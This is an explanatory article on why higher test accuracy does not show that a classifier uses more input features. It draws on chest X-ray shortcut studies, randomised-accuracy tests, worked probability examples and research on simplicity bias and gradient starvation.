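# Does higher test accuracy show that a model uses more input features?

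## What does it mean for a classifier to use a feature?

Feature reliance means that a model's output depends on some part or property of its input. An image classifier that answers "cat" whenever a picture contains pointed ears relies on the ears. A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. In modern machine learning, developers train it rather than write its rules by hand. They give it a training set, which is a large set of correctly labelled examples, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. They then run it on a test set of examples held back from training. Its test accuracy is the share of test examples it labels correctly, and this is the usual figure for ranking models.

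People often read more into test accuracy than it shows. If model B beats model A on the same test set, they infer that B uses more of the input. An example from *On the Effects of Artificial Data Modification* (Marcu and Prügel-Bennett, 2022) shows why this inference is appealing. Two models separate cats from trucks. Model A identifies cats solely by their pointy ears, while model B takes a more holistic approach. If some cats in the test set have folded ears or face away from the camera, A gets them wrong, but B can still rely on fur, legs and tail. In this case, B scores higher because it uses more of the picture.

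However, the story is that using more features leads to higher accuracy, while the inference is from higher accuracy to the use of more features. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett were also studying a different question. They asked what happens when someone covers the ears, and whether the cover itself adds misleading edges to the picture.

### What test accuracy takes for granted

Test accuracy is an estimate of how well a model will do on examples outside its training set. Write $f$ for the classifier, $(x, y)$ for an input with its label, and $\mathcal{D}$ for the source of the data. The quantity that developers want is

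$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x)=y\}\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. The average over the test set approximates this, provided that the test examples come from $\mathcal{D}$. Developers usually secure that by splitting one collection in two. Any quirk of the collection then turns up on both sides of the split, and a model that exploits the quirk in training gets credit for it in testing. Marcu (2023), in *Data Matters*, calls the result "a very crude estimation" and illustrates the danger with chest X-rays.

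A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which makes the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a plastic tube to drain the air, so many X-rays labeled "pneumothorax" in public collections show patients who already have a tube. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) found tubes in 80% of the pneumothorax cases in one such collection's test set. It also measured the AUROC of a reproduction of CheXNet, a well-known network for reading chest X-rays. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The model reached 0.87 on the whole test set, 0.94 for cases with a tube and 0.77 for cases without one. The overall figure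 does not show that the model did worse on untreated patients, who most need a detector.

Rueckel, Trappmann and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Confounding Thoracic Tubes and Pleural Dehiscence Extent*, ran two existing algorithms, including CheXNet, on 6,434 X-rays of patients lying on their backs and recorded which X-rays showed tubes. They compared pneumothorax patients without tubes to patients with tubes but no pneumothorax, so that relying on the tube would give the wrong answer. The algorithms' power to tell these groups apart was "completely eliminated". Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022), in *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, reported CheXNet's results in more detail and added a test on emergency-unit X-rays without tubes. The ranges below cover small, medium and large pneumothoraces.

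| X-rays in the comparison | CheXNet's AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original published result | 0.889 |
| Pneumothorax with tube vs. no pneumothorax, no tube | 0.801–0.875 |
| All X-rays of patients lying down | 0.722–0.818 |
| Pneumothorax without tube vs. no pneumothorax, tube | 0.483–0.593 |
| Emergency unit, no tubes in any image | 0.719 |

In Marcu's retelling, the model predicted pneumothorax *only* when traces of tubes were present. This overstates what the scores show. A program that detected only tubes would score close to 0 in the fourth row, where no patient with a tube has a pneumothorax, and 0.5 in the last row, where there are no tubes. CheXNet scored around 0.5 in the fourth row and 0.719 in the last. Its output therefore reflected some information about the lung, which the effect of the tubes roughly cancelled out in the fourth row. It was still a poor detector, whereas the consensus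 of the radiology residents scored 0.964 on the same emergency images.

Newer models still have this problem. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained a standard image network on X-rays in which tubes and pneumothorax mostly appeared together. It scored 0.995 on test images where the presence or absence of a tube matched the label and 0.226, far below chance, where it did not. They also added a small classifier to each of two large pretrained medical image models, which they left otherwise unchanged. These models did better on the mismatched images, scoring roughly 0.57 and 0.64, but still well below their scores of about 0.9 on the others.

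Without changing the standard network, Kina and Petersen then rescaled its scores separately for patients with and without a tube. The AUROC became 0.73 on both kinds of test image. Information about the tube alone could not produce that result, so the original scores must also have contained some information about the lung, though the tube affected them much more. It seems better to treat reliance as a matter of degree than to ask whether a model "really" detects the lung or the tube.

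### Predicting the label and driving the output

Whether a feature predicts the label is a property of the data, but two models given the same data can differ in whether they rely on that feature.

In a follow-up study, *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) addressed the tube problem by outlining the pneumothorax itself in the training images, so that training rewarded the algorithm for finding the right place as well as the right label. An intermediate version, with outlines for about half of its positive training cases, scored 0.767 on pneumothoraces with tubes and 0.601 on those without. The final version, with outlines for all positive cases and more varied training data, scored 0.892 and 0.831. It depended on tubes much less than the intermediate version did, even though tubes were an equally good clue in the test images for both.

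A model can also ignore a feature that predicts the label. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) trained networks that ignored even perfectly predictive features. So we can't tell which features a model uses just by finding which ones predict the label in its training data. Santurkar (2021) argues in *Machine Learning Beyond Accuracy* that researchers should study which features models use as well as which labels they predict, because models can succeed on benchmarks in ways quite unlike those people imagine.

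### Three senses of "feature"

Researchers use the word "feature" in at least three ways. It can mean a single coordinate of the input, which for an image is the value of one pixel. It can mean a region, such as the patch of pixels that shows the ears. Or it can mean an attribute, such as colour, shape or texture, which isn't tied to particular pixels.

The number of features a classifier uses depends on what counts as a feature. Shah and colleagues describe a classifier that has to tell white swans from bears. Colour alone gives the right answer for nearly every animal except white polar bears, while shape could be almost perfect. Suppose a model averages the colour of the whole photograph and answers "swan" if the result is pale enough. Its output depends on every pixel, so it uses the entire image if features are pixels, but only one feature if they are attributes such as colour and shape.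 A claim that model B uses more features than model A can therefore be true under one definition and false under another, and covering up parts of the image will not settle a question about colour or texture.

Another difficulty with attributes is that people choose which ones to list. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) examines the features that deep networks learn without human design. It concludes, in part, that networks mainly exploit simple, brittle patterns, which tiny, carefully chosen changes to an image can disrupt. Few people would think to list such patterns alongside "ears" and "fur", so a test that covers only named attributes could miss them entirely.

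### Randomised accuracy

Shah and colleagues give a precise test of reliance for features that are coordinates or blocks of coordinates. Choose a set $S$ of coordinates and write $S^c$ for all the others. Take an example $(x, y)$ from the data. Keep its label and its values on $S^c$, but replace its values on $S$ with new ones, $\overline{x}^S$, drawn independently of the label from the distribution that those coordinates have in the data. In practice this can be as simple as copying the $S$ part from another example picked at random. Write $\overline{\mathcal{D}}^S$ for the distribution of the altered examples. The $S$-randomised accuracy of $f$ is

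$$\mathbb{E}_{\overline{\mathcal{D}}^S}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x)=y\}\big].$$

This is ordinary accuracy computed on data from a different source. The new values on $S$ are realistic on their own but carry no information about the label.

A made-up version of the X-ray case shows how the test works. Each X-ray is reduced to two coordinates: whether there is a tube, and whether the lung looks collapsed. Half of the patients have a pneumothorax, and each coordinate matches the diagnosis 80% of the time, both for patients who have one and for those who don't. One model predicts from the tube alone and another from the lung alone. Both have a test accuracy of 0.8, so accuracy doesn't distinguish them. Shuffling the tube values among the patients lowers the tube model's accuracy to 0.5, because those values are no longer related to the diagnosis. The lung model's accuracy stays at 0.8.

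Shah and colleagues work with two classes, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. If randomising $S$ lowers accuracy to 0.5 and randomising $S^c$ leaves it unchanged, they take this as a sign that the model relies exclusively on $S$. They also check the AUC, which measures how well the scores rank the two classes, and the logits, the raw scores from which the model derives its answer. They count a model as indifferent to $S^c$ only if randomising $S^c$ leaves its logits essentially unchanged.

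This extra check matters when features are redundant, meaning that one can stand in for another. For example, a model might take a majority vote among three features, each of which always matches the label. Randomising any one of them still leaves a correct majority, so accuracy stays at 1. Someone who tested one feature at a time and looked only at accuracy would conclude that the model uses none of the three. The raw vote reveals the dependence because it changes half of the time, from three against none to two against one. Randomising two features together also reveals it. If both values come from the same randomly chosen example, they are wrong together half of the time, and accuracy falls to 0.5.

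### Breadth of reliance and robustness to removal

A model's breadth of reliance is the number of distinct features its output depends on. For the majority voter, it is three. A model's robustness to removal is how much of its accuracy it keeps after someone removes chosen features, that is, changes the input so that they no longer carry information about the label. Greater breadth makes a model more robust only if the model can do without some of the features it uses. The majority voter can cope with the loss of one feature. A model that answers "cat" only if it finds ears, whiskers and a tail also depends on three features, but it misses the cat if any one of them is hidden.

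A model that uses few features can also look robust if the removed features are ones it doesn't use, so a robustness figure means little unless we know what was removed. For example, hiding the tail does not affect a model that relies only on ears. Marcu found a similar pattern in a real network trained without mixing images. The network performed well when Marcu hid the pixels that mattered least to its output, but very badly when as little as 10% of the most important pixels were hidden. Marcu concludes that it relied on a very small number of features.

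A test that covers part of an image also needs a baseline, which is the model's accuracy on intact images. Many studies report only accuracy with a patch over the image, which Marcu and Prügel-Bennett show can be misleading. They tested the same models on typical and unusual images from CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Accuracy was already lower on the unusual images before any patches were added (about 67% against 76% for an ordinary network), and it fell at the same rate on both sets as the patches grew. Looking only at accuracy with patches would therefore have made the models seem less robust on the unusual images. The same problem arises with two models that differ in test accuracy, so a fair comparison of their robustness has to account for each model's accuracy on intact images.

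## Why does higher accuracy not imply that more features are used?

In the story about cats and trucks, the more accurate model uses all the features the other model uses, plus others. But a model that uses one good feature can also be more accurate than a model that uses several poor ones. A small made-up example shows this with exact numbers.

### One good feature against three weaker ones

Suppose a label is heads or tails with equal probability, and four features, $x_1$ to $x_4$, are also each heads or tails. The first, $x_1$, matches the label 95% of the time, while $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ each match it 80% of the time. Given the label, the features are independent, so an error in one doesn't change the probability of an error in another. Three models, A, B and C, predict the label (A and B are not the two cat models).

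Model A outputs $x_1$ and ignores the rest, so its accuracy is 95.0%.

Model B outputs the majority of $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$. It is right when all three match the label or when exactly two do:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896.$$

Model C combines all four features in the best possible way. For independent features like these, the best rule is a weighted vote, a result that *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) credits to Nitzan and Paroush. A feature that is right with probability $p$ gets the weight $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the logarithm of its odds of being right. Adding these weights is the same as multiplying the odds, which are 19 to 1 for $x_1$ and 4 to 1 for each of the others. If only two of the weaker features disagree with $x_1$, their combined odds are $4 \times 4 = 16$ to 1, which is less than 19 to 1, so $x_1$ wins the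 vote. If all three disagree, their combined odds are $4^3 = 64$ to 1, so they outvote $x_1$. Model C therefore outputs $x_1$ unless the other three all disagree with it.

There are two ways for Model C to be right. Either $x_1$ is right and the others are not all wrong, or $x_1$ is wrong and the others are all right:

$$0.95 \times (1 - 0.2^3) + 0.05 \times 0.8^3 = 0.9424 + 0.0256 = 0.968.$$

Model A uses one feature and Model B uses three, but A's accuracy is more than five points higher. Someone who saw only their test scores and concluded that A used more features would be wrong. The usual inference does hold for Model C, which has the highest accuracy and uses the most features.

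### Taking a feature away

Suppose we replace one feature with a fresh coin toss that is independent of the label. Each feature already comes up heads half of the time, so the model's accuracy after the replacement is exactly the randomised accuracy that Shah and colleagues define.

Model A without $x_1$ is guessing, and its accuracy falls to 50.0%.

Suppose a coin flip replaces $x_2$ in Model B. The two remaining features are both right 64% of the time, and in those cases B is right whatever the coin shows. They disagree 32% of the time, and the coin breaks the tie correctly in half of those cases. B's accuracy is therefore $0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80$.

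Model C depends most on $x_1$. Half of the time the coin that replaces $x_1$ happens to match the label, and C is right unless the other three are all wrong. Otherwise C is right only if the other three are all right:

$$0.5 \times 0.992 + 0.5 \times 0.512 = 0.752.$$

If C loses $x_2$ instead, the same reasoning gives $0.95 \times (1 - 0.5 \times 0.04) + 0.05 \times (0.5 \times 0.64) = 0.947$.

| Model | Features used | Accuracy | With $x_1$ replaced | With $x_2$ replaced |
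|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 95.0% | 50.0% | 95.0% |
| B | 3 | 89.6% | 89.6% | 80.0% |
| C | 4 | 96.8% | 75.2% | 94.7% |

Model C has the highest accuracy, followed by A and then B. C also has the greatest breadth of reliance, but B comes second and A third. After each model loses its own most important feature, B is the most accurate, followed by C and then A. Ranking the models from smallest to largest loss in accuracy gives the same order (9.6, 21.6 and 45 points). Accuracy, breadth of reliance and accuracy after the loss each rank the models differently, so none of them can be used as a measure of another.

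Without $x_1$, Model C is also less accurate than it could be. Model B gets 89.6% from the other three features, but C's rule still gives the coin toss that replaces $x_1$ the weight of a 95% accurate feature. C already uses the other three features, but it doesn't weight them in a way that would make up for the loss.

A count of features doesn't show this kind of imbalance. Influence is a finer measure. *Boolean PCSPs through the lens of Fourier Analysis* (2026) defines a feature's influence on a yes-or-no function as the probability that flipping the feature changes the output. In Model B, each of the three features has an influence of 0.32, because flipping one changes the output only when the other two disagree. In Model C, $x_1$ has an influence of 0.48 and each of the others only 0.07, so although the model uses four features, three of them rarely affect its output.

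### Why robustness does not measure breadth either

The drop in accuracy after removing a feature doesn't show how many features a model uses. Model A uses one feature and its accuracy collapses without it, while Model B uses three and loses little accuracy when that feature is removed. But a model that computes the parity of several uniformly random bits uses every bit, and its accuracy still falls to chance when any one of them is removed.

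Suppose that the features are three independent fair coins and the label is their parity, which is "odd" if an odd number of them show heads and "even" otherwise. A model that computes this parity has 100% accuracy. If we replace any one feature with a fresh toss, the new coin differs from the old one half of the time, and each difference changes the parity, so accuracy falls to 50%. Model A's accuracy also fell to 50% without $x_1$, though A uses one feature and the parity model uses three. The majority voter in the previous section also used three features, each a perfect copy of the label, but it lost no accuracy when one was removed.

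A model that always answers "heads" uses no features, so removing features from its input can't lower its accuracy. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) similarly notes that tiny, deliberately misleading changes to an input can't affect the answer of a classifier that gives the same answer to everything.

Ordinary training can produce models that compute parity. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman et al., 2022) describes training many kinds of neural network on strings of 10, 20 or 30 random bits, where the label was the parity of two, three or four of them. For every combination reported in the main experiments, the networks reached 100% accuracy in at least a fifth of 25 training runs at one or more of the training speeds tried. Most of the networks stayed near chance for a long time and then improved abruptly.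 One reason is that the parity of an incomplete set of the relevant bits matches the label only half of the time, so a model that uses only two of three relevant bits scores no better than one that uses none. The paper shows that the networks gradually came to depend more on the right bits while their accuracy was still flat, and that accuracy rose only late in training.

### Redundant data and broad models

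What separates the majority voter from the parity model is how the data spread information about the label across the features. Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, measure this with two averages. The average degree of redundancy, $\bar r$, is the number of individual features that can each supply a typical piece of information about the label. The average degree of vulnerability, $\bar v$, is the number of features that such a piece of information cannot do without. Write $I(X_i;Y)$ for the mutual information between feature $X_i$ and the label $Y$, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and $X_{-i}$ for all the features except $X_i$. Then

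$$\bar r = \frac{\sum_i I(X_i;Y)}{I(X;Y)}, \qquad \bar v = \frac{\sum_i I(X_i;Y \mid X_{-i})}{I(X;Y)}.$$

The numerator of $\bar r$ adds up what each feature reveals alone, and the numerator of $\bar v$ adds up what each reveals once all the others are known. Gutknecht and colleagues calculate both for three simple data sources. The last column below follows from the sources' definitions.

| How the label relates to three features | $\bar r$ | $\bar v$ | Fewest features a perfect model can use |
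|---|---|---|---|
| Each feature is a copy of the label | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| The label is the parity of the three | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| The label equals the first; the others are unrelated | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two averages can both be zero, so they are not simply opposites. With three features, for example, any two can reveal the label even though no single feature reveals anything about it. Removing any one feature then leaves two that still reveal the label.

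Redundancy and vulnerability, as defined here, are properties of the data, while breadth is a property of a model. If the input contains three copies of the label, a model that uses only the first copy scores 100%, the same as one that takes a majority vote of all three. That first model's accuracy drops to 50% if a coin toss replaces the copy it uses. Redundant data make it possible to build a model that stays accurate after losing a feature, but training does not necessarily produce one.

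### What does follow from a high score

There is a valid inference from accuracy to feature use, though it is weaker than the usual one. For a set of features $S$, write $x_S$ for their values and consider every possible rule $g$ that looks only at them. The best attainable accuracy from $S$ is

$$\mathrm{acc}^*(S) = \max_g \Pr[g(x_S) = y].$$

If a model's accuracy is higher than $\mathrm{acc}^*(S)$, the model uses something outside $S$. Otherwise it would be one of the rules $g$ and could not beat the best of them.

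The best attainable accuracy from $x_1$ alone is 95.0%, so Model C's 96.8% shows that it uses at least one other feature. In this example, any model that exceeds 95.0% must use all four features, because no set of three can. Adding $x_2$ and $x_3$ to $x_1$ doesn't raise the limit, since their combined odds of 16 to 1 never outweigh the 19 to 1 of $x_1$. The three weaker features without $x_1$ reach only 89.6%. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar data source in which a model needs many very weak features to get above 99%.

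A model's accuracy therefore sets a minimum on how many features it uses. In the four-feature example, the minimum is one feature for any accuracy above 50% and up to 95.0%, and then it jumps to four. Higher accuracy can raise this minimum and never lowers it, so the intuition that better models use more features is partly right. But accuracy sets no maximum, since a model with modest accuracy may use any number of features badly. How informative the minimum is also depends on the data. If three features are all copies of the label, one is enough for any accuracy up to 100%, whereas if the label is the parity of the three, any accuracy above chance requires all of them.

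The same reasoning applies to comparisons between models. Model B takes a majority vote of $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$, which is the best possible use of those features, so when Model A is more accurate, we can conclude that it uses a feature B doesn't. That feature is $x_1$, and A uses fewer features than B overall. If B had made poor use of its features, we could not conclude that A uses a different one, because A might have made better use of the same ones.

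Beating the limit for $S$ also doesn't show which feature outside $S$ the model uses. *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem* (John, Kohavi and Pfleger, 1994) gives an example with five yes-or-no features. The label indicates whether $X_1$ and $X_2$ differ, $X_4$ is always the opposite of $X_2$, and $X_5$ is always the opposite of $X_3$. No model can beat 50% without $X_1$, so a perfect score proves that a model uses $X_1$. It also proves that the model uses $X_2$ or $X_4$, but not which, because each can replace the other. The paper calls $X_1$ strongly relevant, meaning that removing it lowers the best possible accuracy, and calls $X_2$ and $X_4$ weakly relevant.

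### Two limits in practice

We rarely know the best attainable accuracy for real images. We could calculate it in the example because we had made up the probabilities. In *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, Guyon and Elisseeff (2003) point out that the relevant probabilities are unknown in real data and hard to estimate. The easiest case, they say, is a feature with a few distinct values, where counting is enough. Counting would work for the presence of a chest tube if someone had labelled every X-ray for it, but not for a 3×3-pixel greyscale patch, which can take $256^9$ different values, far more than the number of images in any collection.

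The score of a second model trained only on $S$ can't substitute for the limit, because it is a lower estimate and the argument needs an upper one. Suppose a network trained only on the backgrounds of photographs reaches 70%, and one trained on whole photographs reaches 75%. The second network may be using the foreground, but it may also be using the background better than the first.

Chance variation in the test set also matters. For a model whose true accuracy is $p$, the standard error of its score on $n$ test items is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At 95% on 10,000 items, that is about 0.22 percentage points, so a model should exceed the limit by more than that, and by about twice that for us to be reasonably confident. Model C's margin of 1.8 points over $x_1$ alone would be unmistakable on 10,000 items. On 100 items, the standard error is 2.2 points, and the margin could easily be due to chance.

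In real comparisons, the accuracies are often much closer. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett trained one network design on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using three methods of mixing pairs of training images. The average accuracies were 94.18%, 94.36% and 94.67%, and the reported spread over repeated training runs was between 0.20 and 0.34 percentage points. This variation matters for a claim that one training method makes networks use more of the image, but not for the argument about a single trained network, which depends on whether that network beats the limit.

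### Extra features that do nothing, or do harm

An extra feature may not improve accuracy, even when the probabilities are known perfectly. Adding $x_2$ and $x_3$ to $x_1$ left the best attainable accuracy at 95.0%. Guyon and Elisseeff note that perfectly correlated features add no information, though features that only look redundant can help by averaging out each other's errors, as $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ do in Model B. John and colleagues saw something similar with decision trees, which classify an example through a series of tests on its features. When they used a search procedure to choose the features for a data set of credit card applications, the tree shrank from 44 nodes to 16 and became slightly more accurate.

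Extra features can also lower test accuracy, because a model learns from a finite training set, where some useless features match the label by chance. Suppose there are 20 training examples and 500 features whose values are set by coin toss. The chance that a given feature matches the label on at least 16 of the 20 examples is about 0.6%, so we expect about three of the 500 to do so. On the training set, these look as good as a feature that really does match the label 80% of the time.

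Now suppose that a model adds two such coins to $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ and takes a majority of all five. On new data the coins are worthless. The model is right if the three real features are all right, if two are right and at least one coin is, or if one is right and both coins are:

$$0.512 + 0.384 \times 0.75 + 0.096 \times 0.25 = 0.824.$$

The model now uses five features instead of three, and its accuracy has fallen from 89.6% to 82.4%. Tsipras and colleagues call such accidental evidence "hallucinated" information and expect ordinary training to give it some weight.

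John and colleagues measured this sort of damage in two artificial tasks. In the first, the label was the parity of five features, and the data also included five random features. A tree-building program trained on 100 examples with all ten features got 50% of the test cases wrong, no better than guessing. After a procedure discarded features one at a time, the error fell to 0%. In the second task, four features determined the label completely, and the program also had one random feature and one that matched the label 75% of the time. The error was 18.8% with all six features and again 0% after some were discarded. The 75% feature did predict the label, but the program split on it first and built a worse tree as a result. These were the only tasks they tried where discarding features changed accuracy significantly, so extra features can cause this harm but don't typically do so.

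A model that uses fewer features can also fit the training data by luck. John and colleagues describe an algorithm that looks for the smallest set of features that determines the label in the training data. Given medical records, it would choose the patient's social security number, which identifies every patient in the training set but is useless for diagnosing anyone else. Training can also leave out features that would have helped, as happens with simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to rely on whatever is easiest to learn.

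## Which useful features do accurate networks ignore?

Researchers can show that a network ignores a useful feature only if they know the feature is useful. Nobody has a complete list of the useful features in ordinary photographs, so most of the evidence comes from data that researchers built themselves. Shah and colleagues made data sets with several features, each of which could predict the label perfectly alone, and varied how complex the features were.

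### Simple and complex features

Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces that a boundary between the classes needs to reach the best accuracy the feature allows. The simplest kind is a linear feature, a single number between 0.1 and 1 for one class and between −1 and −0.1 for the other. Its boundary needs only one piece, a cut at zero. In a *k*-slab feature, the two classes occupy *k* alternating intervals along the number line. With three slabs, one class sits in the middle and the other on both sides, so separating them takes two cuts. Five slabs take four cuts, and seven take six.

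Their main synthetic data sets have 50 features. In one, the first feature is linear and the other 49 are 5-slabs. In another, the first is a 5-slab and the other 49 are 7-slabs. They also built an image version, in which each image joins a handwritten digit from MNIST with a photograph from CIFAR-10. Every image in one class pairs a zero with a car, and every image in the other pairs a one with a truck.

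The networks reached 100% accuracy by using only the simplest feature. When Shah and colleagues randomised that feature in the synthetic data, the AUC fell to about 0.5, the level of guessing. When they randomised the other 49 features together, the AUC stayed at 1.00. The logits also barely changed, so the stable AUC did not conceal a reliance on those features, as the majority voter's accuracy did. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way. On the joined images, four well-known image networks had an AUC between 0.50 and 0.54 with the digits randomised and 1.00 with the photographs randomised. The photographs still contained plenty of information about the label, since GoogLeNet, one of the four, reached 95.4% when trained on the photographs alone.

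The networks could learn the complex features. After Shah and colleagues deleted the simple linear feature from the synthetic data, the same networks reached 100% accuracy using the slabs, with the same number of training examples. When the linear feature was present, the networks ignored the slabs even if there were 249 complex features and only one simple one. Changing the optimiser, the scale of the starting weights or the usual measures against overfitting didn't help. Starting from a network that already relied on slabs did help, but that network still picked up the linear feature as soon as it was available and came to depend much less on the slabs.

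### When the simplest feature is a worse one

Test accuracy on those data sets was already perfect, so the ignored features could not have improved it. Shah and colleagues therefore made the linear feature unreliable. For 10% of the examples, they drew its value from between −0.1 and 0.1 regardless of the label, so a model using only that feature could reach at most 95% accuracy. Each of the other 49 features, all 7-slabs, could still predict the label perfectly.

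Fully connected networks of six sizes scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on the test set. Randomising the noisy feature reduced their accuracy to about 50%, so they were still relying on it alone. When Shah and colleagues removed the noisy feature from the data, networks of the same sizes learned the slabs and scored about 100%. The noisy feature, which was easier to learn but less predictive, had therefore lowered accuracy by about five points.

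Training accuracy was higher, between 98.4% and 99.9%. The networks fitted the noise in the linear feature instead of learning a slab that would have classified those examples correctly. Shah and colleagues tried 180 combinations of training settings for each network and kept the best, though they note that another variant of the training procedure might still work.

A score clearly above 95% would have proved that a network used at least one slab. With a score just below 95%, only the randomised scores show whether it did.

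### Ensembles and adversarial training

An ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks, can use features that some of those networks ignore. Shah and colleagues found that this improved accuracy when the features were equally simple, but not when one was simpler than the rest. When every feature was a 5-slab and there were too few examples to learn well, each network scored about 75%. Networks with different random starting weights relied on different slabs, and ensembles of five and ten networks improved accuracy by roughly 15% and 20%. When the data instead had one noisy linear feature, with the noise raised to 50%, every network relied on that feature and made the same mistakes, so ensembles of three, five and ten all stayed at 75%.

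They also tried adversarial training, in which the network trains on inputs with small changes chosen to cause errors. On the joined images, this raised accuracy under attack from almost zero to 98–99%, but the networks still ignored the photographs. In a synthetic test with ten 5-slabs and ten 7-slabs, adversarial training made networks combine several 5-slabs but no 7-slabs. The networks would have needed the 7-slabs too to resist larger changes, but training with changes that large failed, leaving accuracy at 50%.

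### Which of two features wins

Counting straight pieces measures ease for slabs but not for colour or shape. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) instead measured ease by how well a feature can be read from an untrained network. They generated images that each showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They trained two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on labels that two of these attributes predicted equally well. To find out what a network represented, they froze it and trained a single linear layer to recover each attribute from its internal activity.

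After training, one attribute was always much easier to recover than the other. In both networks, colour was easier to recover than shape, and shape was easier than texture. The order was the same in the untrained networks. In AlexNet, the attribute that was harder to recover was sometimes even harder to recover after training than before, although it predicted the label perfectly. Hermann and Lampinen also report cases in which an easier feature suppressed a harder one that predicted the label better, much as the noisy linear feature did.

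These results concern what a network represents, which can differ from what it relies on. A linear layer may be able to recover a feature that has no effect on the network's answer.

An experiment in Marcu's thesis shows how easily the half of a stacked image that a network relies on can change. Marcu extended the stacked images to ten classes, placing a digit of class *k* above a CIFAR-10 photograph of class *k*. To test the network, Marcu paired the digits and photographs at random and compared its answers with each half's label separately, where guessing would score 10%. Marcu then repeated the training with FMix, which pastes irregular regions of one training image into another, and applied it only to the digits.

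| Training | Agreement with the digit's label | Agreement with the photograph's label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.57% | 10.04% |
| FMix on the digit half | 11.61% | 86.60% |

Other ways of mixing images had the same effect. Marcu argues that mixing made the digits more complex than the photographs, so the same preference for simplicity now favoured the photographs. This is plausible, but a half-image made of two digits is also a less reliable clue to the label than one clear digit, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations. It also gives no sign that the network came to use both halves. Mixing seems to have replaced one dominant feature with another, so it would be wrong to say the second network uses more of the image.

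### Why learning stops early

Shah and colleagues prove that this preference arises in a small network trained on simplified data. The first input, $x_1$, equals the label, which is +1 or −1. The second, $x_2$, is 0 when the label is −1, and +1 or −1 at random when the label is +1, so this 3-slab feature also determines the label. The remaining inputs are noise. The network has one hidden layer of units between the input and the output.

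Gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly changing each weight in the direction that reduces the loss, a measure of error. At every step, a hidden unit's weight on $x_1$, written $w_1$, moves by about $\eta v/2$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $v$ is the unit's fixed effect on the output. Its weight on $x_2$, written $w_2$, moves on average by

$$\frac{\eta v}{4}\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{w_1+w_2}{\lVert \bar w\rVert}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{w_1-w_2}{\lVert \bar w\rVert}\right)\right],$$

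where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\lVert \bar w\rVert$ is the size of the unit's weights on the noise. The two terms come from examples with $x_2=+1$ and $x_2=-1$, and they cancel when $w_2=0$. Since $w_2$ starts close to zero, it hardly moves.

Meanwhile, $w_1$ keeps growing, and each step raises the score of the correct class by about $\eta/4$. The theorem uses a loss that reaches zero once this score is 1, which takes about $4/\eta$ steps. By then there is almost no error left to correct, and $w_2$ has not had time to grow. With $d$ inputs, the weights on $x_1$ end up roughly $\sqrt d$ times as large as those on $x_2$, while test error approaches zero as $d$ increases.

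Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, describe a similar process for cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers use. For two classes, write $m$ for the score in favour of the correct class. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and the strength with which an example pulls on the weights is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

An example on the decision boundary, with $m=0$, has a pull of 0.5. Once an easy feature has raised $m$ to 5, the pull is about 0.007, or roughly 75 times weaker. If the example also contains a harder feature, it now contributes very little to learning that feature.

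In one experiment, a network learned to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points on a plane. When the crescents interlocked, it learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and the vertical position. When a slight shift left a narrow gap between the crescents, the horizontal position was enough to separate them, and the network learned a nearly straight boundary that did not use the vertical position. Training for longer did not restore the curve, nor did several standard changes to the training method or the network.

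Pezeshki and colleagues also prove a general version, but only for two interacting features, two classes and extremely wide networks, whose output they treat as a linear function of the weights. Under these assumptions, strengthening the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. They propose replacing the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large logits. The new penalty keeps the easy feature from making the network so confident that the examples stop influencing training. In the crescent experiment, it restored the curved boundary.

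They point out that starvation can also be useful. If the dominant feature is just as reliable in the test set, ignoring weaker features may prevent overfitting. Networks that ignore these features could then have higher test accuracy, the opposite of what happened with the noisy linear feature.

### Never learned, or learned and outvoted?

A network might fail to use a feature because it never learned the feature, or because its last layer gives the feature too little weight. Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues (2022) propose in *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that networks learn both simple and complex features but make many copies of the simple ones. They trained a network to tell handwritten ones from fives, with the ones coloured in shades of red and the fives in shades of green. Of the 32 units feeding the last layer, 26 closely tracked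 the colour and only four tracked the shape. The network scored 99.9% on test images coloured like the training images and 59.1% when the colours were random.

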